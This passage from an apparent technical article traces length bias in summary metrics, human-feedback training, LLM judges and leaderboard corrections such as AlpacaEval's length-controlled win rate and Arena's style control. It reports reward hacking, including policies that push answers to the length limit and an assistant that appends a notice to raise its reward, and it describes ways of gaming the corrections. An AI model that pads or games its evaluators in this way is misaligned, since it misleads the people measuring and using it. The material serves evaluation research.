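They judged the correction by whether it brought the metrics' ranking of 14 systems closer to a ranking by human coherence grades. With α = 1/4, the rank correlation rose by 0.1 on average, equivalent to about five of the 91 pairs of systems changing to the right order. That value of α was the best of nine on the same summaries, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated. The correction raised chrF's correlation from 0.34 to 0.62 but lowered ROUGE-1's from 0.36 to 0.30.

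Sun and colleagues' random baseline did less well in this test. It lowered the correlation for ROUGE-1 to 0.25, raised the correlation for ROUGE-2 from 0.19 to 0.23, and made almost no difference on average across all 14 metrics. Coherence is an odd standard for either method, because a length correction is supposed to show which system chose better content, and a summary's sentences can fit together well even when its content is poorly chosen.

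### What is known since 2025

Language models have taken over much of the scoring, so the ROUGE results are now mostly of historical interest. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) found that LLM-based metrics clearly outperformed ROUGE-L and BERTScore, whose correlations on its data were negative. But length still affected both kinds of metric. When the study sorted answers into five groups by length, each kind behaved differently from group to group, and the pattern was not the same for both. *Penalizing Length* cites a 2025 result by Domhan and Zhu, who found that LLM-based evaluators of translations mark fewer errors in longer texts and rank the systems less accurately.

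Researchers still disagree about what makes a score unbiased. *ContrastScore* (2025) measures a metric's length bias by the correlation between its scores and the length of the texts, and treats a weaker correlation as better. But if the longer summaries contain more of what matters, a metric with no correlation is missing that difference. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) gives separate scores for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, so that a reader can see when a system is complete but wordy. Its overall score is the plain average of the three, so a point of conciseness counts as much as a point of completeness. NIST's 2002 bonus fixed the trade-off in much the same way. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that there is no settled method for evaluating long summaries reliably.

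Some researchers have gone back to comparing summaries of about the same length. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026), a study of how LLM judges choose between human and machine summaries, kept only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words and told the models to write 100. This left 286 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and 276 from a second collection. The 100-word instruction is a target, like those DUC set before 2004, so a model can still overshoot it.

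## 2019 to 2026: preference comparisons reward length too

Summarization was also where researchers first trained language models on human preferences at scale. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI tried it in 2019, but their labelers (the people paid to compare summaries) liked text copied from the source and often disagreed with the researchers about quality. For OpenAI's second attempt, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues supervised the labelers more closely and collected almost 65,000 comparisons. They also limited the length of the summaries and statistically corrected for length after the judging.

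### A range of 24 to 48 tokens

Stiennon and colleagues used Reddit posts, whose writers often add a short summary headed "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). They kept only the 123,169 posts whose summaries had between 24 and 48 tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, so this is roughly 18 to 36 words. The models had to write the best possible summary in fewer than 48 tokens.

First, a model was trained to imitate the authors' summaries by supervised learning. Labelers then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices by giving each summary a score. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the first model so that its summaries scored higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

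The labelers' instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, and conciseness came fifth. OpenAI's web article *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that the labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models ended up writing at the longest allowable length. The human summaries were spread over the whole range of allowed lengths. The people who wrote them did not know about the limit, because the researchers imposed it later by discarding posts. Only the models were rewarded for filling the space, whereas at DUC every team knew the limit and could write up to it.

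One of the posts is by a man about to go on a first date at the beach. His own summary has 21 words, the supervised model's has 25, and the one by the model trained on human feedback has 28. Only that last summary mentions that he will be cycling there, but it also ends with "Thanks!"

### Setting the lengths equal

Labelers preferred the summaries of the larger feedback-trained model, which had 6.7 billion parameters, to the authors' own about 70% of the time. To find out how much of this came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons. It predicts the labeler's choice from the identity of the two summarizers and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths:

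log-odds that A beats B = a(A) − a(B) + b × log(length of A / length of B)

Here a(A) and a(B) measure how good each summarizer is apart from length, and b measures how much labelers value length. If the lengths are equal, the logarithm is zero and the last term disappears. The remaining terms give the corrected preference, which was about 65%.

Suppose the model's summary had 48 tokens and the human's had 36. The log-odds are 0.85 at 70% and 0.62 at 65%, so b × log(48/36) must equal the difference, 0.23, which makes b about 0.8. A summarizer that wrote 10% more than an equally good rival would then gain about two percentage points.

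A tie would be 50%, so the correction removed about a quarter of the model's lead over the human summaries. Length explained more of the gap between the model and the supervised model of the same size, about a third. Because length is a mediator here, the correction also removes credit for details like the cycling.

The regression assumes that extra length is worth the same whichever model writes it. Stiennon and colleagues could group the summaries by length to check their conclusion without that assumption. The feedback-trained model beat both the supervised model and the human summaries at every length. This check needs human and model summaries of the same length, which is one reason they had set the range. They had noticed that the trained models wrote near the top of it and wanted enough human summaries there for comparison.

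### News articles, where the lengths hardly overlapped

Stiennon and colleagues also tried their Reddit-trained models on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, where they had no such range. Labelers rated each summary from 1 to 7, and a linear regression estimated how much the rating rose with length:

| | Average length in characters | Average rating | Gain per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback-trained model | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
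| Reference summary | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| T5, trained on news summaries | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |
| First three sentences | 475 | 6.23 | 0.34 |

The first three sentences of the article beat the reference by 0.69 points. According to the regression, they would have scored 5.68 if shortened to the reference's length, so about four fifths of their lead came from length.

The same correction favours the feedback-trained model, which wrote the shortest summaries in the table. OpenAI reported that the model's summaries rated higher than the references after controlling for length. Extending the model's trend to 314 characters gives a rating of 6.46, the highest in the comparison. But the model hardly ever wrote summaries that long. Their lengths had a standard deviation of only 30 characters, which puts 314 more than four standard deviations above the average. If the model's rating instead rose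 with length at the same rate as the rating for the first three sentences, it would reach 5.72, and its lead over the reference would shrink from 0.92 to 0.18. Stiennon and colleagues warn that the two are difficult to compare directly.

A year later OpenAI tried a third approach, for summaries of whole books. Labelers in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) had to treat each summary's length as its budget, so if one summary had 100 tokens and another 200, they decided which used its own budget better. The researchers also set hard limits, from 128 tokens for a passage to 384 for larger parts of the book, and cut off any excess before labelers saw it, as NIST had done. They found that length had an insignificant effect on quality and did not correct for it. The instruction may have helped, but they did not compare it with ordinary instructions on the same summaries.

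### A weak preference and its effect on training

The labelers' preference for length was fairly weak. When both Reddit summaries came from the same supervised model, labelers chose the longer one 57% of the time, and the reward model scored the longer one higher 60% of the time.

Another test showed a clearer difference between the reward model and people. Stiennon and colleagues had some labelers improve existing summaries and others compare the improved versions with the originals. When the improved version was longer, people and the reward model each preferred it 89% of the time. When it was shorter, people still preferred it 76% of the time, but the reward model only 66% (the paper's main text gives 63%). The reward model also preferred a post's title printed twice to the title printed once in about 42% of cases.

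Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever raises the score, and length is very easy to change. A mild preference for longer summaries was therefore enough to push the models' summaries up to the length limit.

### Answers with no source and no reference

A summary can take only so much from its article, and in Sun and colleagues' tests the F1 of news summaries stopped rising at about 100 words. General assistants have no comparable stopping point. With no source article to limit it, a useful answer about how to take up gymnastics can describe the first class and then go on to equipment, injuries and cost. There is also no reference summary to indicate whether 50 words or 500 is normal.

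The judge's preference also plays a larger role than ROUGE did in most summarization research. Teams at DUC adjusted their programs to the scoring rules. When developers train an assistant on preferences, the predicted preference is the training target, so a judge's preference for long answers influences the next model even if no developer wants longer answers.

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much preference comparisons reward length. They trained small assistants, based on Meta's Llama-7B, on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by reader votes, and RLCD contains conversations with machine-generated preferences.

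| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer before reinforcement learning, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average answer afterwards | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Pairs in the data where the longer answer is preferred | 56% | 60% | 63% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

To isolate the effect of length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards within each range before and after training. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length.

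The 2% figure is less certain than it looks, because the answers before and after training had little overlap in length. When Singhal and colleagues used a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, WebGPT answers grew only to 120 tokens, which allows a fairer comparison. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15%, which is still small, though the total gain was also much smaller.

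People preferred longer answers only slightly more often, as they had at OpenAI, yet the reward models' scores closely tracked length. Singhal and colleagues traced this to the training examples. The reward models had trouble learning from most pairs, and in the few they learned easily, people had tended to prefer the longer answer. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher.

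### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that ignores the content of the answer:

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|

The target was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Simulated judges built on OpenAI's models compared the results with answers from the starting model:

| Win rate against the starting model | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
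|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight ordinary answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

A reward based only on length thus did about as well as one trained on tens of thousands of preferences. The judges' liking for long answers can't fully explain this, as the bottom row shows. On WebGPT, the longest of eight ordinary answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting kept the model from padding with repetition and led it to write more descriptively. If so, part of the improvement was real, even though the reward measured only length.

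Their attempts to prevent the growth in length had mixed results. A direct penalty on length worked on RLCD, though it lowered the win rate somewhat, but on WebGPT and Stack the reward then failed to improve during training. They also tried removing preference pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where the model's answers shrank to 148 tokens and still beat those from standard training 57% of the time. On WebGPT it left a reward model that predicted people's choices little better than chance, and on RLCD it hardly reduced the correlation between reward and length.

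### Do LLM judges favour length more than people do?

The first reports that LLM judges favour verbose answers, by Zheng and colleagues and by Saito and colleagues, also date from 2023. Later papers found the same tendency in judges of speech and images. In *AudioJudge* (2025), every model tested favoured the longer of two spoken answers that people had rated as equally good. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that a wordier version of an answer with the same meaning sways judges of images and text more easily than the order of the answers does.

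People like longer answers too, so a judge that picks them 60% of the time may be matching human preferences. To show that judges favor length more than people do, a study needs human choices on the same pairs. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) includes these choices for long answers to questions. GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice on 419 pairs in the test sample, and in 248 of them (59%) it picked a long answer where people had preferred a concise one. The imbalance is modest because many of its other errors went the opposite way.

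In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026), the preference for length depends on the readers. The paper compares GPT-5.1's choices with Reddit users' preferences on two advice forums, where they agreed only about 30% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. On the forum for academics, users tended to prefer concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal ones. Reddit votes are a rough measure of quality, since jokes can also collect many votes. In the Stack data, by contrast, the longer of two technical answers had more votes in 60% of pairs.

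### Twelve judges in seven languages

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison so far. Annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages on five criteria, with ties allowed, and twelve LLM judges did the same. Each judge saw every pair in both orders. Counting a tie as half a vote for each answer, the judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons on average, and people chose it in 60.2%. Ten of the twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than people did.

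| Criterion | People choosing the longer answer | Judges choosing it | Gap in points | Ties among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 65.4% | 66.8% | +1.4 | 42.7% |
| Naturalness | 59.4% | 65.9% | +6.5 | 38.4% |
| Truthfulness | 57.2% | 63.4% | +6.2 | 72.4% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 57.2% | +6.2 | 94.6% |
| Overall quality | 67.8% | 71.0% | +3.2 | 13.8% |

The gap for safety comes mostly from how often people and the judges called ties. People called 95% of those comparisons a tie, which keeps their figure near 50%, while the judges called far fewer. Across all the criteria, when a judge picked a winner that people hadn't, it picked the longer answer 69% of the time, so length seems to work partly as a tie-breaker for these judges.

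*AudioJudge* had also found the bias mainly where the answers were close in quality. Only about 20% of its pairs were ties and no particular model benefited, so the ranking of the models hardly changed. Two closely matched chat models would produce many more near-ties, and if one of them usually wrote more, it would win most of them.

The results also vary by language:

| Language | People choosing the longer answer | Judges choosing it | Gap in points | Gap without three unreliable judges |
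|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 53.9% | 61.4% | +7.5 | +8.2 |
| French | 60.5% | 63.6% | +3.1 | +5.2 |
| Hindi | 77.0% | 74.2% | −2.8 | +0.4 |
| Norwegian | 52.7% | 61.6% | +8.9 | +9.7 |
| Spanish | 53.6% | 62.5% | +8.9 | +10.8 |
| Urdu | 63.9% | 72.1% | +8.1 | +10.7 |
| Yoruba | 59.5% | 58.8% | −0.7 | +0.5 |

The last column leaves out three small judges that often failed to give a usable verdict. Without them, the average gap rises from 4.7 to 6.5 points, and no language has a negative gap.

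These averages can hide opposite tendencies. In French, the judges favoured the longer answer 10.5 points less than people did on relevance but 14.7 points more on truthfulness. The high human figure for Hindi may reflect a preference for GPT-4o-mini's writing, which would look like a preference for length because its Hindi answers averaged 298 words, while the other four models averaged between 120 and 207. Mikhailov and colleagues warn against attributing the differences to language alone, since the sets also differ in size and the English set used a different group of models from the rest. A single annotator labelled each comparison, with a review afterwards, so the study can't measure disagreement between annotators.

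Among the judges, GPT-4o-mini had the largest gap at +11.3 points, followed by Llama 3.3 70B (+9.9), Claude Sonnet 4 (+6.6), GPT-5 (+3.7) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (+2.8). In English, GPT-5 favoured the longer answer 4.4 points less than people did. None of these models is recent. Mikhailov and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol to help prepare the paper, but not as judges.

In Soumik's test, where the longer answer expanded the shorter one without adding facts, Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly favoured the expansions and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly disfavoured them. Yet Claude has the larger gap in PRIMEAPE, because the tests measure different things. Claude may recognise pure padding but still reward real detail more than the annotators did, while Gemini may reward padding that is rare in ordinary answers. A judge's "length bias" score therefore depends on what the extra words contain.

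The effect also depends on how much longer one answer is. For overall quality, Mikhailov and colleagues found a gap of −0.2 points when the answers differed in length by less than 25%, and +9.1 when one was at least twice as long as the other. They note that longer answers also differ in content, so the larger gap can't be entirely due to a preference for length. The near-zero gap doesn't rule out bias on those pairs either, because when answers are similar in length, there is little extra text for a biased judge to favour.

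## 2024 to 2026: correcting win rates for length after the fact

AlpacaEval's developers knew early on that their judge favoured long answers. They randomised the order of the answers in each pair but did not correct for length, because people in their data had similar biases. Dubois and colleagues write that this stopped being acceptable once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, because model developers could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people.

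In 2024 users of the leaderboard proposed two simple corrections. One, Viet Hoang Tran Duong's length-balanced win rate, splits the instructions into those where the model wrote more than the baseline and those where it wrote less, then gives the two groups equal weight. Suppose a model writes more on 600 instructions and wins 60% of them, and writes less on 200 and wins 40%. Its raw win rate is 55% and its length-balanced win rate is 50%.

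Balázs Galambosi and a pseudonymous user called Teortaxes suggested the length-normalised win rate, which divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Sun and colleagues had similarly divided F1 by a random summarizer's score. The length-normalised score is no longer a true win rate. For example, two models' scores against each other don't have to add up to 100%.

### The regression

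Galambosi then worked with Dubois and colleagues on a third version, the length-controlled win rate. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, then predicts the verdicts again with the length difference set to zero.

For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, the regression is:

log-odds that m beats b = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The model term, θₘ − θ_b, measures how much better m is than the baseline apart from length. In the length term, d is the length of m's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of d across the instructions. The function tanh is nearly linear around zero but flattens towards −1 and 1, so each further increase in length counts for less. The coefficient φ is the weight of length in the verdict. In the instruction term, γₓ is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b is how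 much that difficulty matters when m is the opponent. This term is meant to make the other estimates more precise, since a baseline may be much better at coding than at other tasks.

Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and the instruction term is zero. When the two answers are equally long, the log-odds are −0.4 and the model has a 40% chance of winning. When the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, tanh(1) is 0.76, the log-odds are 0.21, and the chance rises to 55%. At two standard deviations it is 59%. In these longer cases, the model wins more often than it loses only because it writes more.

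The length-controlled win rate leaves out the length term, converts the log-odds into a probability for each instruction, and averages them:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic((θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ)

Here logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Swapping the two models changes the sign of every term, so the corrected win rate w becomes 1 − w, as the raw win rate does.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the instructions once, from the verdicts on all of the more than 120 models on the leaderboard. They then fit the remaining coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the published scores of the others.

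Fitting them separately also gives each model its own φ, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had used one length coefficient for every pair of summarizers. This can change how two models rank. Claude 2 wrote slightly shorter answers on average than the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and had the higher raw win rate, 17.2% against 15.8%. A correction that treated every model's length alike should have kept Claude 2 ahead, but the corrected win rates are 28.2% for Claude 2 and 30.2% for GPT-4. A model's correction depends on which instructions it wrote more on and how it did on them, which its average length doesn't show.

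### What the correction changed

Dubois and colleagues first checked whether a developer could still change the score just by asking for longer or shorter answers. They compared concise, ordinary and detailed answers from six models with GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

| | Concise: raw | Concise: corrected | Ordinary: raw | Ordinary: corrected | Detailed: raw | Detailed: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
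| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 4.5 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 2.9 | 6.8 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the correction removes nearly 90% of the win rate gained by being detailed and 70% of the win rate lost by being concise. The remaining loss may be justified, since a concise answer can omit something useful.

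The paper summarizes the improvement as a fall from 25% to 10% in the standard deviation across the three prompts, relative to the average score. This makes the correction look more uniform than it was. In percentage points, the range narrowed a lot for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, but only from 13.8 to 12.2 points for the older GPT-4, and it widened for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Alpaca. Percentage points are also a slightly unfair measure, because the correction raised all the low scores, and low scores have less room to vary. On the log-odds scale, which the regression uses, the range narrowed for every model except Alpaca. After the correction, Claude 2.1 could still gain five points by being wordy, which brought it level with the older GPT-4's ordinary answers.

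The correction also reordered the leaderboard of March 2024:

| | Average length relative to the baseline | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate | Places gained or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.68 | 29.0 | 40.4 | +5 |
| Mistral Large | 0.66 | 21.4 | 32.7 | +10 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 0.56 | 15.8 | 30.2 | +20 |
| Snorkel's Mistral, best of 16 answers | 1.28 | 34.9 | 30.0 | −8 |
| Guanaco 13B | 0.87 | 3.5 | 3.0 | −12 |

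Proprietary models, which often wrote less, generally moved up. The models that fell most were open ones trained on preferences, which fits the suspicion that some of them had been exploiting the judge's bias toward longer answers. Guanaco wrote less than the baseline on average, yet the correction lowered its score by about half a point, enough to drop it twelve places near the bottom of the table.

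It is harder to say whether the new order was better. Dubois and colleagues compared it with Chatbot Arena, a website where people send a request to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, the highest of any benchmark they knew of. The improvement narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

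The Arena ranking used in this comparison had no correction for length, and Arena's voters like long answers too. A higher correlation with that ranking therefore can't show that the regression separates quality from length. The higher correlation does suggest that the raw AlpacaEval score rewarded length more than the voters did, and that the correction brought the two closer.

### When every answer is longer

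The regression can separate the effect of length from that of quality only if the length term varies. Suppose a model's answers are all 300 to 500 words longer than the baseline's, and the differences have a standard deviation of 60 words. Dividing the differences by 60 gives values from 5 to 8.3. Since tanh(5) is 0.9999, the length term is within 0.01% of φ on every instruction.

The model term is also the same on every instruction, so the data reveal only the sum of the two. If the model wins 70% of its comparisons, and the instruction term is left out for simplicity, that sum has to be about 0.85. All of these splits fit the verdicts equally well:

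| Model term | Length term | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.42 | 0.42 | 70% | 60% |
| 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 50% |
| −0.41 | 1.25 | 70% | 40% |

The model might be much better than the baseline or clearly worse. Testing on more instructions wouldn't show which if the model's answers were still hundreds of words longer than the baseline's.

The software still returns a single number because the fit includes regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients. The penalty normally has little influence when there are hundreds of comparisons, but here it alone determines how the 0.85 is divided between the model term and the length term. If it penalises the squares of the two terms equally, the total penalty is smallest when each term gets half of the 0.85, and the corrected win rate is 60%. If it penalises the length term three times as heavily,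 the model term gets three quarters of the 0.85 and the corrected win rate is 65%. If it penalises only the length term, the model term gets the full 0.85 and the win rate stays at 70%.

Replacing tanh with a straight line would make the two terms distinguishable, because verdicts at 300 extra words could then differ from verdicts at 500. But predicting the result at equal length would require extending that line 300 words beyond the nearest observation. The same problem arose in OpenAI's 2020 work on news summaries, where hardly any of the model's summaries were as long as the references.

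Such extreme cases are presumably uncommon on AlpacaEval, where instructions call for anything from a sentence to an essay. Milder cases are more common. If a model's answers are mostly one to three standard deviations longer than the baseline's, the tanh values range from 0.76 to 0.995, which leaves little variation for estimating φ.

A model can also learn a habit that pushes it in this direction. Zhu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning*, trained assistants to tailor answers to a user's profile. With an ordinary reward model, the assistant started adding a short notice after its answers, and its reward rose sharply although the answers had improved little. A notice of fixed length increases every difference d by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. A short notice does little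 harm, but a long enough one would move all the answers onto the flat part of the curve.

Zhu and colleagues evaluated their models with a reduced regression that has only the model and length terms, as AlpacaEval's maintainers recommend. Only the length term varies between instructions in this regression, so if that term saturates, there is just a single constant to estimate.

### Truncated answers and constant answers

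Developers can exploit the length correction itself. Dubois and colleagues tested one such attack on their own method. They took GPT-4's answers, kept those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters.

The raw win rate of this broken system was 3.7%, since a judge rarely prefers an answer of a few characters. But in the regression, the system loses whenever its answer is short and wins whenever its answer is as long as the baseline's. Its losses therefore appear to be caused by shortness, and its predicted win rate at equal length rises to 25.9%.

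To prevent this, they penalise large values of φ, so that the fit attributes poor results to the model before attributing them to length. The penalty lowers the gamed win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw win rate. They report that it hardly changes scores that haven't been gamed.

The attack reveals a flaw in the method, but it wouldn't have paid off in this form. Every version of GPT-4 on the leaderboard had a corrected win rate of at least 30.2% with its answers intact. The length-balanced win rate did far worse in the same test, because it gives the two groups equal weight however small one of them is. If a system loses 800 short answers and wins five long ones, its length-balanced win rate is 50%. This is how the three corrections compare:

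| | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Variation across the three prompts | Points gained by truncating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |

Simple division is more robust to truncation than the regression and performs nearly as well on the other measures. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression partly because its result can still be read as a win rate.

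However, the penalty that guards against truncation makes the saturated case worse. A fit that attributes wins to the model before length will count a constant surplus of 400 words as quality. A developer who understood this would lengthen every answer by the same amount and avoid large differences in length between answers. Weakening the penalty would close that loophole but reopen the one for truncation.

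Later in 2024, researchers found that a program giving the same answer to every instruction could score near the top of such benchmarks, and no correction for length could have prevented this.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no baseline model, so it needs a way to combine votes on thousands of different pairs. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every model m a strength βₘ and assumes that:

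probability that A beats B = logistic(β_A − β_B)

Arena scores are the model strengths that best fit the votes, rescaled to resemble chess ratings. On that scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

In August 2024 the group behind the site explained a correction it called style control in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Many users had wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The correction adds four terms to the log-odds, for the length of the answers in tokens and for the number of headers, bold passages and lists. (Chat models write these in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting.) Each feature is a relative difference:

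(amount in A's answer − amount in B's answer) / (amount in A's answer + amount in B's answer)

A 20-token difference therefore gives a large value when the answers have 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) and a very small one when they have 500 and 520 (0.02). AlpacaEval's length term would treat both differences the same. The formula equals tanh of half the logarithm of A / B, so it follows the log ratio that Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries but levels off when one answer is much longer than the other. An answer twice as long as the other gets 0.33, and one ten times as long gets 0.82.

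Arena fits a single coefficient for each feature across the whole site. This mostly avoids the problem of the saturated example, because Arena can estimate the effect of length from battles between other models and apply it to a model that always writes long answers. But the method assumes that extra length helps every model equally, whatever the request.

LMSYS published the coefficients for three versions of the regression:

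| | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four features | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

LMSYS normalised the features so that their coefficients could be compared. If this means each feature was scaled to a standard deviation of one, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival wins 56% of the time, an advantage of about 43 Elo points. The formatting coefficients shrink when length is included, and the one for lists shrinks most. Answers with more lists are usually longer, so the list coefficient had included some of the effect of length.

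Five of the models in LMSYS's table had shared sixth place before the correction. They are listed here with Claude 3 Opus, the model that rose the most:

| | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
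| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, the two small models that had surprised people, dropped the furthest of the five. On a subset of difficult requests, GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to 11th, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. LMSYS wrote in its introduction that Llama 3.1 405B also rose "substantially", but it stayed sixth overall and gained only one place on the difficult requests.

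LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and formatting was secondary. This is right about individual votes, but formatting mattered at least as much for the ranking. Correcting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus up eight places, while correcting for length alone moved it up two. The ranking also depends on how much the models differ in length and formatting on average. If two models write equally long answers but one uses lists everywhere and the other hardly ever does, even a small coefficient for formatting adds up over thousands of votes. Part of the "formatting only" effect must also be due to length.

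LMSYS acknowledged that its analysis was observational. A model that explains its reasoning step by step will write more and also be right more often, and the regression can't separate how much each contributes to the model's success. The group said it hoped to run randomised trials on the effects of length and formatting.

### The corrections in late 2026

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control. Its coding, image and video leaderboards come in one version only. By the summer of 2025, style control seems to have been the default for ordinary chat. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site returned to the plain Bradley-Terry model by default for its search leaderboard in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently. This contradicts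 the assumption that one coefficient suits every request, and Arena suspended the correction for search while it studied the matter.

In April 2025 LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* noted that recent models had become more emotionally expressive, and proposed adding two features to the correction: the number of emojis and the answer's tone, on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. LMArena promised to extend this to all categories, and again warned that the analysis was observational. This type of correction covers only the features someone has thought to measure, so a developer who can no longer gain from lists may still gain from a cheerful tone.

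Arena reports that it added two correction terms to its regression in May 2026. It had started turning 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through, and found that voters favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns. The new terms correct for these two preferences. Unlike a length term, they can't take away credit for anything a model did, because its position on the screen and the earlier conversation are fixed before it writes.

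Arena's *FAQ* gives the ease of adding such features as one reason for using the Bradley-Terry model. In December 2025 the company released its ranking code, including the part that handles style, as LMArena's *Arena-Rank* describes.

On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.2 million votes. Arena (2026) lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,527 points and Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 in 15th place with 1,493, a gap of 34 points. If length still had its 2024 coefficient, writing one standard deviation more than every opponent would add 43 points. No model exceeds all its rivals in length that consistently, but a third of that advantage, about 14 points, would move a model from tenth place to third. With models this close, the choice between the two versions of the leaderboard can decide the order near the top.

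Style control doesn't correct for other ways of improving a score. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes companies testing models privately on Arena and publishing only selected scores. When a company tests many versions and reports only the best score, that score tends to be high partly by luck, regardless of what the regression adjusts for. Since September 2025, if Arena has tested a model anonymously, it has marked the model's score as preliminary until the model collects enough votes after release.

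Arena-Hard-v2, an automatic benchmark from the same group, uses an LLM judge instead of public votes to compare responses to difficult requests and creative writing prompts. Like Arena, it includes length and Markdown terms in a Bradley-Terry regression, so it also assumes that length has the same effect on judgments for every model.

Researchers may still prefer to report length separately. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) lists Arena-Hard-v2 scores next to the average number of tokens. Training a small Qwen model for quality alone raised its average score on three benchmarks from 20.5 to 32.0 and its average output from 3,792 to 4,207 tokens. When the training also rewarded brevity, but only among answers that were already better than average, the model scored 32.3 with 2,845 tokens. The second result is preferable even without a regression,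 because it is shorter and scores at least as well, which is the rule Napoles and colleagues had proposed for sentence compression. The token counts include the model's reasoning before the answer, so they measure how much text the model generates rather than how long the answer looks to a judge.

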